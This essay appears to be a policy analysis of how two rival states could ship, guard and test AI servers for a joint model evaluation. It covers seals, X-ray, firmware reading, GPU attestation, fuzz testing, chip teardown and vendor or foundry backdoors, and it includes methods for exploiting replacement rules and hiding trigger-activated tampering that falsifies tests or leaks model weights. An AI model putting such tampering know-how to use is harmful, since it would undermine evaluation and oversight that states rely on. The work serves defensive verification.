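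In a dispute, the two teams should write down the facts they agree on, such as times, places and who was present, without assigning blame. If they can't agree within a day whether a crate was ever out of sight, they should discard the server by default and share the cost, so that no escort has to accuse anyone in order to reject it.

A cheater could exploit easy rejection, however. Suppose the draw sent eight clean units to the site and left eight spares, one of them altered. The cheater can secretly damage the seals on a clean unit's crate so that the unit is discarded and replaced. If the replacement is chosen at random from the spares, it has a 1 in 8 chance of being the altered unit. After four replacements, the chance that the altered unit has been sent in is 50%.

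Some rules would limit this. Discarded units should go to the laboratory of the state that had no access to them, so that a state that altered one risks exposure. The states should also set a maximum number of replacements, perhaps two in a shipment of eight. If more are needed, they should give up the whole shipment and draw again from stock that neither has had time to tamper with.

The spares should travel on a different day and by a different route from the servers. If they share a truck or plane, one accident or one airport shed that the escorts cannot enter can force the states to discard both the servers and their replacements.

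## Acceptance testing on arrival

When the crates reach the jointly guarded site, the two states have to decide whether to use the hardware inside. Acceptance testing has to establish whether these are the units both teams sealed at the warehouse, and whether they are the agreed model, with the agreed parts and firmware and nothing extra.

Inspectors check whether a server has changed since packing by comparing it with photographs, serial numbers and weights recorded at the warehouse. To check whether it was sound to begin with, they need an outside standard, such as the vendor's design files or a reference unit (one they trust more than the rest).

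Checking soundness is the harder job, and AI servers are badly suited to it. In *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) set out what American inspectors would need from radiation detectors that Russia was to build for a plutonium store at Mayak. They wanted simple hardware with no unneeded functions, complete documentation, and little or no operating system, since they thought inspectors generally could not authenticate one. An AI server fails most of these requirements. Geelhood and colleagues added that if inspectors can't establish that a measuring system is credible, it would be much cheaper to trust the host's word about the canisters. Similarly, if acceptance testing can't give the evaluating state real confidence in the servers, it would be cheaper for that state to trust the model owner's reports about the model.

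It makes sense to start with tests that leave a server untouched and end with those that destroy it, because opening a case or switching on a machine can change the evidence. Warner, Tanner and colleagues (2017), in *Authentication and Certification Approach*, followed this order when they tried out a checklist for treaty equipment on a handheld radiation detector. They began with non-destructive laboratory tests of its hardware and software, to get a baseline for judging copies of the instrument in the field, and left more intrusive tests for later.

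### Before anyone opens a server

Each team first compares its seals with its own images of them. The teams then open the crates together and read every serial number aloud against the signed list, as ICANN's volunteers do with their security modules. This detects a swapped crate or tray, but not a relabelled part or anything that happened before packing. Either state could misuse the check by treating every scratch as suspicious, perhaps to delay a test that it expects to go badly.

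Weighing is quick and reveals almost nothing secret, so neither state has much to gain from misusing it. Inspectors should weigh trays rather than whole racks. A scale with an error of 0.1% could be off by almost 2 kilograms on a rack of nearly two tons, which is enough to hide a lot of electronics, but by only 30 grams on a 30-kilogram tray. It is best to compare each tray with its own weight at packing, because even trays that no one has tampered with may differ slightly in solder or glue. Even a very good scale will miss a chip swapped for another of the same size.

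X-rays can show an added component or wire without anyone opening the case. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, which helps when boards overlap, but thick metal coolers still hide some of what is under them. A scanner at the site also won't show the inside of a chip in enough detail. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that the non-destructive methods either need a synchrotron (a large particle accelerator) or have limited resolution.

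Stolen X-ray images would help a competitor copy the vendor's boards and help either state plan where to hide something in a later spare, so the images should stay at the site under two locks. The states also need to agree on the X-ray dose, since too much radiation can damage memory chips.

### Comparing circuit boards

With the covers off, inspectors can photograph the boards and look for differences from a trusted reference unit. Brotz calls this an exact comparison in his 2019 slides for Sandia. In a functional comparison, engineers instead check a board's layout against its netlist, the list of which component connects to which. This can reveal a connection that isn't in the design. An exact comparison reveals only differences between the two boards, so inspectors will miss a hidden part if the reference unit has it too.

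Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, a joint project of Sandia and Britain's AWE, list four things an inspector wants to establish:

- The design does what the requirements call for and nothing else.
- No step between the design and the finished plans has added a function.
- The built system matches the verified design.
- Nobody alters the system in operation.

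Buyers of commercial servers would have to skip the first two unless the vendor shares its design files. Without those files, the best available references are probably the units that went to the two states' laboratories after the draw. Once a laboratory has examined a board thoroughly and found nothing wrong, photographs of that board become a standard for the boards at the site.

Inspectors also need to know how accurate their comparison is. Brotz proposed testing this by taking a trusted netlist, making several modified versions, turning them all into board layouts, and checking whether the method passes the correct layout and flags the others. Two states could do the same with real boards, much as a manufacturer could hide altered chips in a batch to measure a laboratory's detection rate.

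Inspectors will also find harmless differences, such as a capacitor from a second supplier, and will argue about them unless the vendor's list of permitted variants is ready before the crates arrive. The greater danger is that opening the server gives someone the best opportunity since the warehouse to plant something inside. Two technicians, one from each state, should do this work together, on camera, with tools that never leave the site.

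### Parts lists and platform certificates

Computer makers already sell tools for a simpler version of this problem. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), practice guide SP 1800-34 from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of an administrator who receives a computer through channels that nobody can verify, such as a shop. Before using it, the administrator wants to know that it is genuine and still has its factory-installed parts.

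The main tool is a platform certificate, a signed list of a machine's parts that the manufacturer normally creates at the factory. The certificate is tied to a security chip in the machine, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), so that nobody can simply copy it to another computer. On a Dell server, the check has four steps:

1. The tool fetches the certificate from the server's management controller.
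2. It checks that the signature leads back to Dell's root certificate, the one that vouches for all the others.
3. It sends the controller a challenge that only the holder of the matching private key can answer.
4. It reads which parts are present, compares them with the list, and reports any mismatch.

Dell's tool needs no network connection, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) stores its certificate in the server so that the server can also be checked offline. Both suit a site where the model owner wants no signals to leave.

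Diamond and colleagues ran these checks on a Dell server, an HPE server, a server with an Intel board and several laptops. To test whether the Intel tool would detect a swapped part, they gave it a different machine's parts file and then the wrong platform certificate, and it rejected both. They also changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring system detected the change.

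These results suggest that the tools can detect mix-ups and crude swaps. They are weak evidence that the tools would catch tampering by a hostile state because, as Diamond and colleagues say, the work was not a red-team exercise, in which specialists play the attacker. They also left out anything that a customer can't verify electronically. The tools build their inventory largely from what the parts report about themselves, so a hidden component that reports nothing won't appear in it, and a replacement that reports the right serial number may pass.

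When a Dell technician changes a part in the field, Dell can sign a new parts list for the altered server. A vendor working with one of the states could give an altered server a valid certificate in the same way. The states should copy every certificate when they freeze the lot, and accept only those copies on arrival.

For later repairs, the states could use a "delta" certificate, which records changes since the original certificate. The machine's owner generally issues it, rather than the manufacturer. At a jointly guarded site, both states could sign one for each replacement part.

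Either state could misuse the inventory check, because it requires starting the server with inspection software that could alter the server. Both states should build the software from the same source code, confirm that their copies have the same hash, and run it from a read-only disk.

### Reading the firmware

Inspectors can have a machine report its firmware, or they can connect a reader to the memory chip and copy out the contents. The first method is much faster, but altered firmware can produce the expected report. In the NIST project, for example, Seagate's hard drives returned signed hashes of their own firmware, and the team compared them with values it had received for the demonstration. The comparison is reliable only if the part of the drive that produces the hash has not been tampered with.

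Direct reading avoids this. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a summary of discussions among US experts on treaty equipment, recommends verifying that installed software and firmware exactly match a "golden copy", the version the parties have agreed to trust. For servers, the vendor would supply the golden copy, and both states would hold its hash.

An exact match is hard to get. Some memory areas legitimately differ from machine to machine because they hold serial numbers, settings or logs. Inspectors have to decode these areas or leave them out of the comparison, and an area they leave out is a good place to hide something. Some code also sits inside a processor where no external reader can reach it. A Vera Rubin rack has more than 300 pieces of firmware, so the states should also expect this test to take a lot of time.

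A match shows that the server contains what the vendor ships, but not that the vendor's version is clean, which is a problem for the design rather than for custody. Most devices that can read a memory chip can also write to it, so they could be misused to change its contents. The states should use readers with no write function and let each other's engineers confirm that.

### Attestation on AI chips

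Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it has loaded. In Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), the process starts with a key fused into the GPU. In outline, it works like this:

1. The GPU starts up and loads only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature.
2. The inspector's computer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
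3. The GPU returns hashes of its firmware and settings together with that number, all signed.
4. The inspector's computer follows the signature back to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the device's certificate, and compares the hashes with reference values.

Attestation detects a counterfeit GPU, outdated firmware or the wrong security settings within seconds, without anyone opening the hardware. NVIDIA also documents attestation for its NVLink 6 switch chip and several network cards, and Intel (2026) offers a service that checks H100 or B200 GPUs together with the protected environment on the CPU.

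Attesting whole racks is newer. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is working on it, across the full Vera Rubin rack. But the abstract of a June talk at the CC Summit (2026) still described attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system as a challenge. No version of attestation would detect a radio glued under a board, because the chips don't measure it.

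The assurance depends on the vendor's keys. NVIDIA provides the certificates for the security chips that check other firmware. These certificates chain to NVIDIA's own root, and it does not support certificates from anyone else. For a switch tray, NVIDIA installs the attestation key before delivery, and the certificate chain includes signing authorities for its manufacturing facilities. NVIDIA also signs the firmware, and its attestation suite provides the reference values and the service that shows whether a certificate is still valid. Anyone who controlled all of this could make an altered GPU pass the checks.

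Attestation protects the two states unequally if the vendor is based in one of them. If the vendor is based in the model owner's country, the model owner gets good evidence that the evaluating state hasn't swapped a GPU. The evaluating state gets much weaker evidence, because it has to assume that its rival could obtain the vendor's signature. If the vendor were in a neutral country, both states could rely on attestation about equally.

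Querying the vendor's services would show the vendor which devices are at the site and when the states are testing them, so the states should download the certificates and reference values beforehand and check the signatures on their own computers. They also need to agree on what to do if the vendor revokes a certificate during the tests, perhaps under orders from its government.

SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 academic researchers used physical access to a server's memory to make attestation give false assurance. AMD responded in October 2025 that it planned no mitigation, because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur similarly count "basic" physical attacks as within the scope of NVIDIA's protection and "sophisticated" ones as outside it. A rival state's weapons laboratory would be among the most sophisticated attackers, so a valid attestation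 signature is not a good reason to accept a server that has spent a night in one state's warehouse.

### Running the servers

Inspectors can next run the same calculations on all the servers and compare their speed, temperature and power use. This would quickly reveal a missing GPU or a slower chip in place of a fast one, but probably not a small hidden device. A server with eight GPUs can draw more than 10 kilowatts, so a device that uses one watt would add less than 0.01% to its power use, well within the normal variation between machines.

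A bigger weakness is that a hidden function may stay inactive until something triggers it. Geelhood and colleagues warned that functional testing alone would miss such a function unless someone supplied the trigger. Testers can search for unknown triggers by feeding the device random inputs, which software engineers call fuzz testing. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a radiation detector.

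One method was designed for an inspector who must hand over a detector so that the host can certify it. Before handing it over, the inspector runs the detector with a secret series of random settings and records the results. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the series. If the new results differ by more than chance would explain, someone has probably tampered with the detector.

Vavrek and colleagues used a sodium iodide detector, an ordinary small computer and a weak source of caesium-137. Each run had 100 measurements of 30 seconds. To compare a measurement with its earlier counterpart, they calculated

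χ²/ν = (1/1,024) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

where p and p′ are the numbers of gamma rays recorded in the same energy channel before and after, and the sum covers all 1,024 channels. If a channel had 400 counts the first time and 440 the second, it would contribute 40² / 840, or about 1.9. Random variation alone gives an average of about 1.

In the first test, the tampered software added 10% false counts only when the computer's clock showed a time between 2 and 3 p.m., the supposed hour of the inspection. The random settings included clock times between 1 and 4 p.m., so about a third fell in that hour. With the alarm threshold set at 2, the untampered system raised no alarms and the tampered one raised 38.

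In the second test, the software added or removed counts to bring the total closer to an expected figure, and 70 of the 100 measurements raised an alarm. This time Vavrek and colleagues had to set the threshold at 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted with its surroundings. The first measurement on the untampered system still exceeded it, which they thought was a false alarm from starting up the detector.

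The method worked because the random settings happened to include the conditions that triggered the tampering. Vavrek and colleagues tested with caesium, and they acknowledge that software that reacted only to uranium or plutonium would have passed. They compare this kind of trick to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

Servers are easier to compare than detectors in one respect. If the software fixes the order of every calculation, servers of the same model should usually give exactly the same output for the same input, so inspectors don't need a statistical threshold. They can also run the inputs on all the servers at once and look for one whose output differs.

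There are far more possible inputs than testers can try. A trigger that responds to one input in a thousand has about a 95% chance of being set off at least once in 3,000 random tests. Testing can't realistically find a trigger that needs one particular 64-bit number, because trying every such number at a billion per second would take 585 years.

The tests are therefore more useful if they resemble the real work. The states could load a dummy model of the same size and structure as the real one and give it mock evaluation questions. If the model owner objects that a realistic dummy reveals too much about its model, it could run that part of the test in private, on its own dummy, as long as nobody can touch the hardware during that time.

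Either state could hide something in the programs it supplies for these tests, so inspectors should wipe the storage and read the firmware again afterwards. The evaluating state could also use the power measurements to learn how the server behaves under different loads, and later infer details about the real model from its power use. The model owner should insist on meters that give only slow, averaged readings.

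### Taking chips apart

In the last test, which destroys the unit, a laboratory can remove the chips, strip them layer by layer and photograph the circuits with an electron microscope. The best public evidence on how well this works began with a 2023 experiment by a team in Germany and Belgium, which Ruhr University Bochum describes in *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

The team had the chips and the design files for four generations of manufacturing technology, with nominal sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one member secretly altered the design files. The others had to find where chip and design disagreed, without knowing what to look for or where. They took several thousand images of the chips' lowest layers and used software to compare them with the design one standard cell (a small block of circuitry that performs a basic logical operation)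 at a time.

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, including every change on the three older chip generations. They missed three on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust could hide a row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells as altered, out of more than 1.5 million.

The team hoped that cleaner images and better software would close the gap. Dorschel and colleagues tested this on the same images in 2026. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell to remove the noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers. Their method found all the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms than the original on three of the four chips.

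They also found a limit that cleaner images of this kind would not remove. Five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns on the 28-nanometre chip, as did one pair each on the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. In most of these pairs, one cell produced the opposite output of the other. Dorschel and colleagues showed, in the design of a small processor that they simulated but did not manufacture, that swapping just two cells at 28 nanometres could remove the barrier between ordinary programs and the protected parts of the system.

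These cells look identical in one set of images. Dorschel and colleagues note that other kinds of microscopy might distinguish them, though using these on a whole chip would be expensive. They did not study whether electrical tests would work. Designers can also leave such cells out of sensitive chips. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), four teams with a total of 23 designers practised a related defence, strengthening chip layouts while three experts played the attackers. Both remedies must be applied during design, so they are not available to two states that buy finished chips.

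The results are discouraging for AI hardware because its chips have many more cells and features much smaller than 28 nanometres. At the 2023 rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms, and someone would have to look at each one. The Bochum team also had the design files, which the two states may not get.

Teardown is much better at finding changes to boards, connectors and memory chips, which are probably the parts that someone with a few hours alone with a crate would have to target. To detect such changes, the laboratories should receive some units that made the same journey as the servers, because units sent straight from the warehouse can't reveal tampering in transit.

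Observers from the other state should attend, as with the units from the warehouse, because the state that runs the laboratory could plant evidence. It could also keep what it learns about the vendor's chips.

### Who tests the instruments

Every test instrument raises the same doubts as the servers. A rigged scanner could show a tampered board as clean, and any instrument the states use to check the scanner would also need checking.

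Kouzes and colleagues faced this problem with the radioactive sources that inspectors use to test detectors, since a host who swapped the source could make a faulty detector look accurate. They suggested sealing the sources, measuring them independently and picking one at random for each test. Recorded signals from a similar system could serve as a further check. They also expected cost to rise faster than confidence, which would never reach 100%. So there is no point in looking for a perfect instrument on which all the other checks can rely.

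Two states can shorten the chain of custody considerably if each brings its own instruments. The evaluating state then has to trust only the scanner it brought from its own laboratory under its own guard, and doesn't have to persuade the model owner that the scanner is accurate. If the two states' scanners give different results, the states investigate.

This works well for instruments that only observe the server, such as cameras and scales. Instruments that connect to it, such as firmware readers and start-up disks, are harder to handle because they can also change it. They bring back the conflict between certification and authentication.

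New START, the treaty that limited deployed American and Russian nuclear warheads, offered a partial solution. According to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could then spend up to eight hours partly taking it apart, with an inspector present. But between uses, the equipment stayed in a facility that the host controlled, which would be enough to disqualify it under the sole-control rule. A jointly guarded site can instead keep instruments in a store with two locks.

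The states could also each supply part of an instrument. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, propose identifying the modules that matter most to one party and letting that party supply them in a way the other can still trust. If this idea were applied to a firmware reader, the model owner might supply the simple part that touches the chip, and the evaluating state might supply the computer that compares the data. Nobody appears to have tried this on servers.

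The states can also test instruments on boards with known changes. If the evaluating state secretly adds a part to a board and a scanner shows nothing unusual, the scanner is either rigged or not good enough, and the states shouldn't rely on it. Kouzes and colleagues say that equipment needs authenticating again after a repair, so the states should treat a scanner repaired by the manufacturer's technician as a new one.

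### A plan for eight servers

Suppose the states need eight servers with eight GPUs each. They ship ten from the random draw because they will take two apart on arrival. Once the seals match, a second draw assigns one server to each state's laboratory, so each laboratory has only a 1 in 10 chance of receiving a particular altered server. The other eight go through the remaining tests in an isolated room with no outside network.

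| Test | Who performs it | Whose instruments | When the states reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and serial numbers | Each state checks its own seals, and both read the numbers | Each state's own readers and images | Wrong number: the server. Counterfeit seal: the whole shipment |
| Weight | Both together | One scale from each state | Both scales show an unexplained change since packing |
| X-ray or CT | Each state in turn, with the other watching | Each state's own scanner | A part or wire that is not in the reference unit |
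| Board photographs | A pair of technicians, one from each state | Each state's own camera | A difference that is not on the list of variants |
| Parts inventory | Both together | A start-up disk that both have built and checked | Any mismatch with the certificate copied at the warehouse |
| Firmware | One state connects the reader, the other watches | Readers drawn at random from a jointly examined batch | Any unexplained difference from the golden copy |
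| Attestation | Each state separately | Each state's own computer, with reference values downloaded earlier | An invalid signature or wrong firmware hash |
| Performance, power and random inputs | Each state writes half the tests | Meters from both states | The same test fails twice |
| Teardown of two servers | Each state's laboratory, with observers from the other | The laboratory's own | An unexplained alteration: the whole shipment |

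Inspectors repeat a failed performance test before rejecting a server, because these tests will produce false alarms. If inspectors take 20 measurements on each of eight servers, and each measurement has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%. If a server is rejected only when it fails the same measurement twice, the chance of wrongly rejecting any server falls to about 1.6%, provided that the errors are independent. The retest also lowers the chance of catching a real change, from 90% to 81% if each test detects it 90% of the time. Inspectors must repeat the exact input that raised the alarm, since a new random input might not activate the hidden function.

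If a server arrives with the wrong firmware, inspectors should disconnect the server and keep it as evidence. They should not load the correct version and carry on, because altered firmware may be able to survive an update or fake one.

As on the journey, either state should be able to reject a server without accusing the other. Rejections should count towards the same limit on replacements, and every rejected server should be torn down with both states present. If two servers show the same unexplained change, the states should reject all ten, because the cause probably lies in the lot or the journey and the remaining servers may have been affected in ways that are harder to detect.

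Servers that pass should go straight from the test room to their racks, with both teams watching. If a technician later replaces a board or updates the firmware, the states should repeat at least the inventory, firmware and attestation tests on that server before it holds the model's weights again.

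## Alterations that custody cannot exclude

Suppose everything goes well. The draw is fair, the escorts never lose sight of a crate, and every server passes its tests on arrival. The servers could still be compromised, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. Custody compares a server with a record that the two states made at the warehouse.
2. Anything already wrong with the server is part of that record, so an unbroken chain of custody delivers the fault intact.
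3. Random teardown finds the fault only if a laboratory takes apart a unit that has it and is able to see it.
4. A state with influence over the vendor could make a change that laboratories can't see, and could put it in every unit.
5. Such a change could leak the model or falsify the tests.

It is hard to dispute that custody preserves any faults already present when it begins, which is the initialization problem from the warhead exercises. The strength of the rest of the argument depends on what a laboratory can detect, how many servers and people a cheater needs, and where the vendor is based.

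### What a few chips show about the others

Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about checking finished chips. Inspectors would have to destroy a leading-edge chip to examine it fully, and the results wouldn't show that other chips are safe, because no known method can prove that two chips are identical. A state could examine dozens, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the next one has a backdoor.

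Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They would strip and scan a random sample of chips, check that each layout matches the one the designer declared, and then check that the layout corresponds to the declared circuit. Semiconductor companies already use these methods in failure investigations and intellectual property lawsuits.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Harack and colleagues ask for proof about every chip, while checking a random sample gives only a good chance of catching someone who has altered many chips.

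Baker and colleagues also worry about speed, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. One of their suggestions is to take 100 copies, strip each to a different layer, and scan them all at once. But this assumes the copies are identical, which nobody can prove. Suppose someone has altered one layer in 5% of the chips. The laboratory looks at that layer in only one chip, so even with perfect images it has a 5% chance of finding the change. Scanning every layer of all 100 chips would raise the chance to 99.4%, but would take 100 times the work. The shortcut is reasonable for detecting a change that affects every chip, but poor for detecting one that affects only a few.

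### One altered server or many

Harack and colleagues distinguish between schemes that a cheater can defeat only by altering a lot of hardware and schemes that fail if a single piece is altered. Random inspection can protect only the first kind. In their example of the second kind, which is close to what the model owner fears, one altered device inside a group of AI chips that share unencrypted data could expose a large amount of that data.

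Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* about a proposed processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check whether the chip's owner is following agreed rules. Evading rules on AI development would require compromising many of these devices, but stealing a powerful model might take only one. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about 1 in 1,000 finished devices. The chance of picking at least one compromised device would be about 63% if a batch contained 1,000 of them, and 0.1% if it contained only one.

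The model owner is thus in the worse position, since the evaluating state can usually tolerate one altered server among eight. The exception is a server with a special job, such as handing out the questions or adding up the scores. If that server is altered, the results from the unaltered ones may not matter, so the states should avoid giving any single server such a job.

The distinction between one-unit and many-unit attacks is less reassuring for changes made early in production. Altering 1,000 finished servers takes far more work than altering one, but a change to the chip's design reaches every copy automatically. However, the change also reaches every other customer who buys the chip, and some of them may examine it.

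### Design

The designer has the best opportunity to alter a chip. Its engineers can write a hidden function into the plans, and so can a company that supplies it with design software or ready-made blocks of circuitry. A laboratory that compared the finished chip with the plans would find that they match. Baker and colleagues therefore say that states which don't trust the designer must also check the design for backdoors.

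A deliberate weakness can look like a mistake. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. If a reviewer found a similar flaw in a chip, the vendor could call it a mistake, and that might be true. Very few people might know about a planted flaw, since colleagues who approved the design would see only a slightly odd choice.

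Aarne and Petrie propose that rival engineers justify every design choice to one another, so that a choice nobody can justify stands out. Two states buying a finished chip would first need the vendor to disclose its design files. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips, so disclosure may do less harm than it seems, though this may not reassure the vendor.

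A state might not have to plant a backdoor, because it can use an existing flaw as one if it learns of the flaw before its rival does. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing that a machine has started up safely. Teardown won't reveal such a flaw as an alteration, because the chip matches the vendor's design.

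Whether anyone would risk planting a flaw depends partly on whether they could explain it away. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography: a party that wants to cheat in secret is deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds the expected gain. With a 1% chance of detection, that loss has to exceed 100 times the gain. If the cheater can plausibly blame a bug, the loss is smaller, and deterrence may fail even though the laboratory did its job.

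### Fabrication

Chip factories, called foundries, pattern each layer of a chip using a template called a mask. Harack and colleagues point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of leading chips. Someone there could in principle change a mask's pattern without the designer's knowledge.

Changing an existing mask in secret would be difficult. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about such a change. Software enforces the approvals, several layers of staff sign off, and engineers test the resulting chips for anomalies. This is good evidence that a lone saboteur would be noticed, but weaker evidence that a government would be, because it could order the company to cooperate and restrict the work to a small, vetted group. Even so, each extra person involved might reveal the change, and Baker and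 colleagues recommend programmes that give whistleblowers regular contact with inspectors and perhaps a reward.

Manufacturers "dope" silicon by adding traces of other elements, which control how each transistor conducts. Cankaya describes research in which a hardware trojan consisted only of altered doping. It added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, so it was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

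Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that inspectors could find "analog" trojans by stripping only part of a chip. That may help with trojans that add a small physical structure, but it would not obviously reveal one that changes only the doping. The laboratory would face the same difficulty as with the look-alike cells in the Bochum images, on a larger scale. Someone at the foundry still has to alter a production step, though, and an observer there might notice this even if the result can't be seen under a microscope.

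Aarne and Petrie describe what serious oversight of production could involve. The factory's machines would make only the agreed design unless an international body authorised a change. Each major bloc would keep at least one person on site. Each chip would go to a randomly chosen outside facility for testing, and intelligence agencies would be rewarded for breaking the system during authorised trials.

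They had a specialised security processor in mind. For leading AI chips, Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance, because observers could learn trade secrets that the companies and their governments regard as a matter of national security.

Foundry oversight also conflicts with a surprise purchase, because it requires the states to announce themselves and then wait for new chips. A surprise purchase looks more realistic for the first tests, since no foundry has to agree to it. If testing continues for years, the states could try to negotiate oversight for a later generation of hardware.

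### Packaging and board assembly

After fabrication, a packaging company joins the processor to its stacked memory, and other companies solder the result to circuit boards. These stages probably suit a cheater with few accomplices, because one skilled technician might be able to add a part to a board without anyone else knowing.

But a technician has to do this one board at a time, without knowing which boards the states will draw. Random selection was designed for this situation. The inside of a chip package is harder to inspect than a board because the memory sits in stacks beside the processor, and a laboratory has to cut the package open to see it properly.

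If the vendor uses more than one assembly plant, the states can make targeting even harder by drawing servers from different plants. They would then need a separate teardown sample for each plant.

### Who signs the firmware

The easiest way to alter every server may be to change its firmware, without involving a factory. Anyone who can use the vendor's signing key can write firmware that every device will accept, and perhaps only a few people would need to know. If they loaded it before the states froze the lot, the first record would include the altered version.

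Comparing the firmware with the vendor's golden copy won't expose the change if both contain it. A better reference would be a copy that an unrelated customer downloaded before the agreement. If its hash differed from that of the version on the servers, the states would know that they had received a special version. The hashes would still match if the vendor had sent the altered version to everyone.

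Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware may also go undetected when a chip checks its own start-up software, because the firmware takes part in the check. They suggest stripping and scanning the memory that holds the first code the chip runs. Manufacturers often burn this code in permanently, in which case neither state can correct a flaw that inspectors find there.

The vendor's government can use the signing key to exert pressure without any secret tampering. It could forbid the vendor to sign an urgent repair, or order the vendor to revoke the certificates of the site's servers. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's authority to approve firmware and give that authority to a party the states choose. At a jointly guarded site, the natural arrangement would be to give each state a key and require both signatures. The vendor would have to help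 set this up, and the states would have to satisfy themselves that it had not kept another key.

### The dispute over the H20

NVIDIA's H20, an AI chip that the company sold in China, recently drew this kind of suspicion. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. Fortune (2025) reported the regulator's concern that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. The meeting came about two weeks after the US government had allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News.

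The regulator said that serious security issues had come to light. In the statement quoted by TRT World, it also cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts who, it said, had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. Both are reasons for suspicion, but neither is a finding from examining an H20.

NVIDIA denied having backdoors that would let anyone control its chips remotely. Its longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that such functions would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA project that combined encryption with built-in government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. This is a plausible reason for a vendor not to want a backdoor, but it can't show a foreign government that there isn't one.

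Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Chinese authorities instead applied pressure through purchasing. By 12 August, they had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)). In September the regulator barred companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from testing another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)*.

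In January 2026, soon after Washington approved sales of the more powerful H200, Reuters reported that Beijing had told customs officers to stop the chips at the border. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* said it was unclear whether the order was temporary. But BGR relays that Chinese companies had ordered about two million H200s for 2026, nearly three times what NVIDIA had in stock.

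NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, and then said it had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). It also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

American lawmakers have moved closer to requiring the kind of tracking that China complained about. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November that NVIDIA staff had privately told him they could implement the bill's tracking measures. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

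On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would stop sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

Both sides of the dispute have commercial and diplomatic motives, so it is poor evidence about whether the H20 has a backdoor. It is better evidence of what would happen if one of two rival states made a similar accusation about evaluation hardware. The vendor would deny it, nobody could prove the denial, and the accuser could stop using the hardware without proving its claim.

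### Does the vendor's home state have an advantage?

A fair draw gives both states the same chance of receiving any particular server, but it doesn't correct for their unequal ability to alter every unit in the lot. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. He thinks a state should distrust any processing chip that wasn't made and assembled in its own country, even after inspecting it.

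It is uncertain how large this advantage is, because using it has drawbacks. If the altered chip also goes to banks, hospitals and the home state's own army, a rival that discovers the backdoor can use it against them. The vendor could also lose customers everywhere. The home state would have to hide the function years before it knows which model the states will test. A function that only leaks information might work with any model, but making a dangerous model look safe would require the chip to detect the tests and change the answers plausibly. A hidden way to load further instructions later seems more likely. The model owner could deliver those instructions in the weight files, or the evaluating state in the test files, since both have to enter the site.

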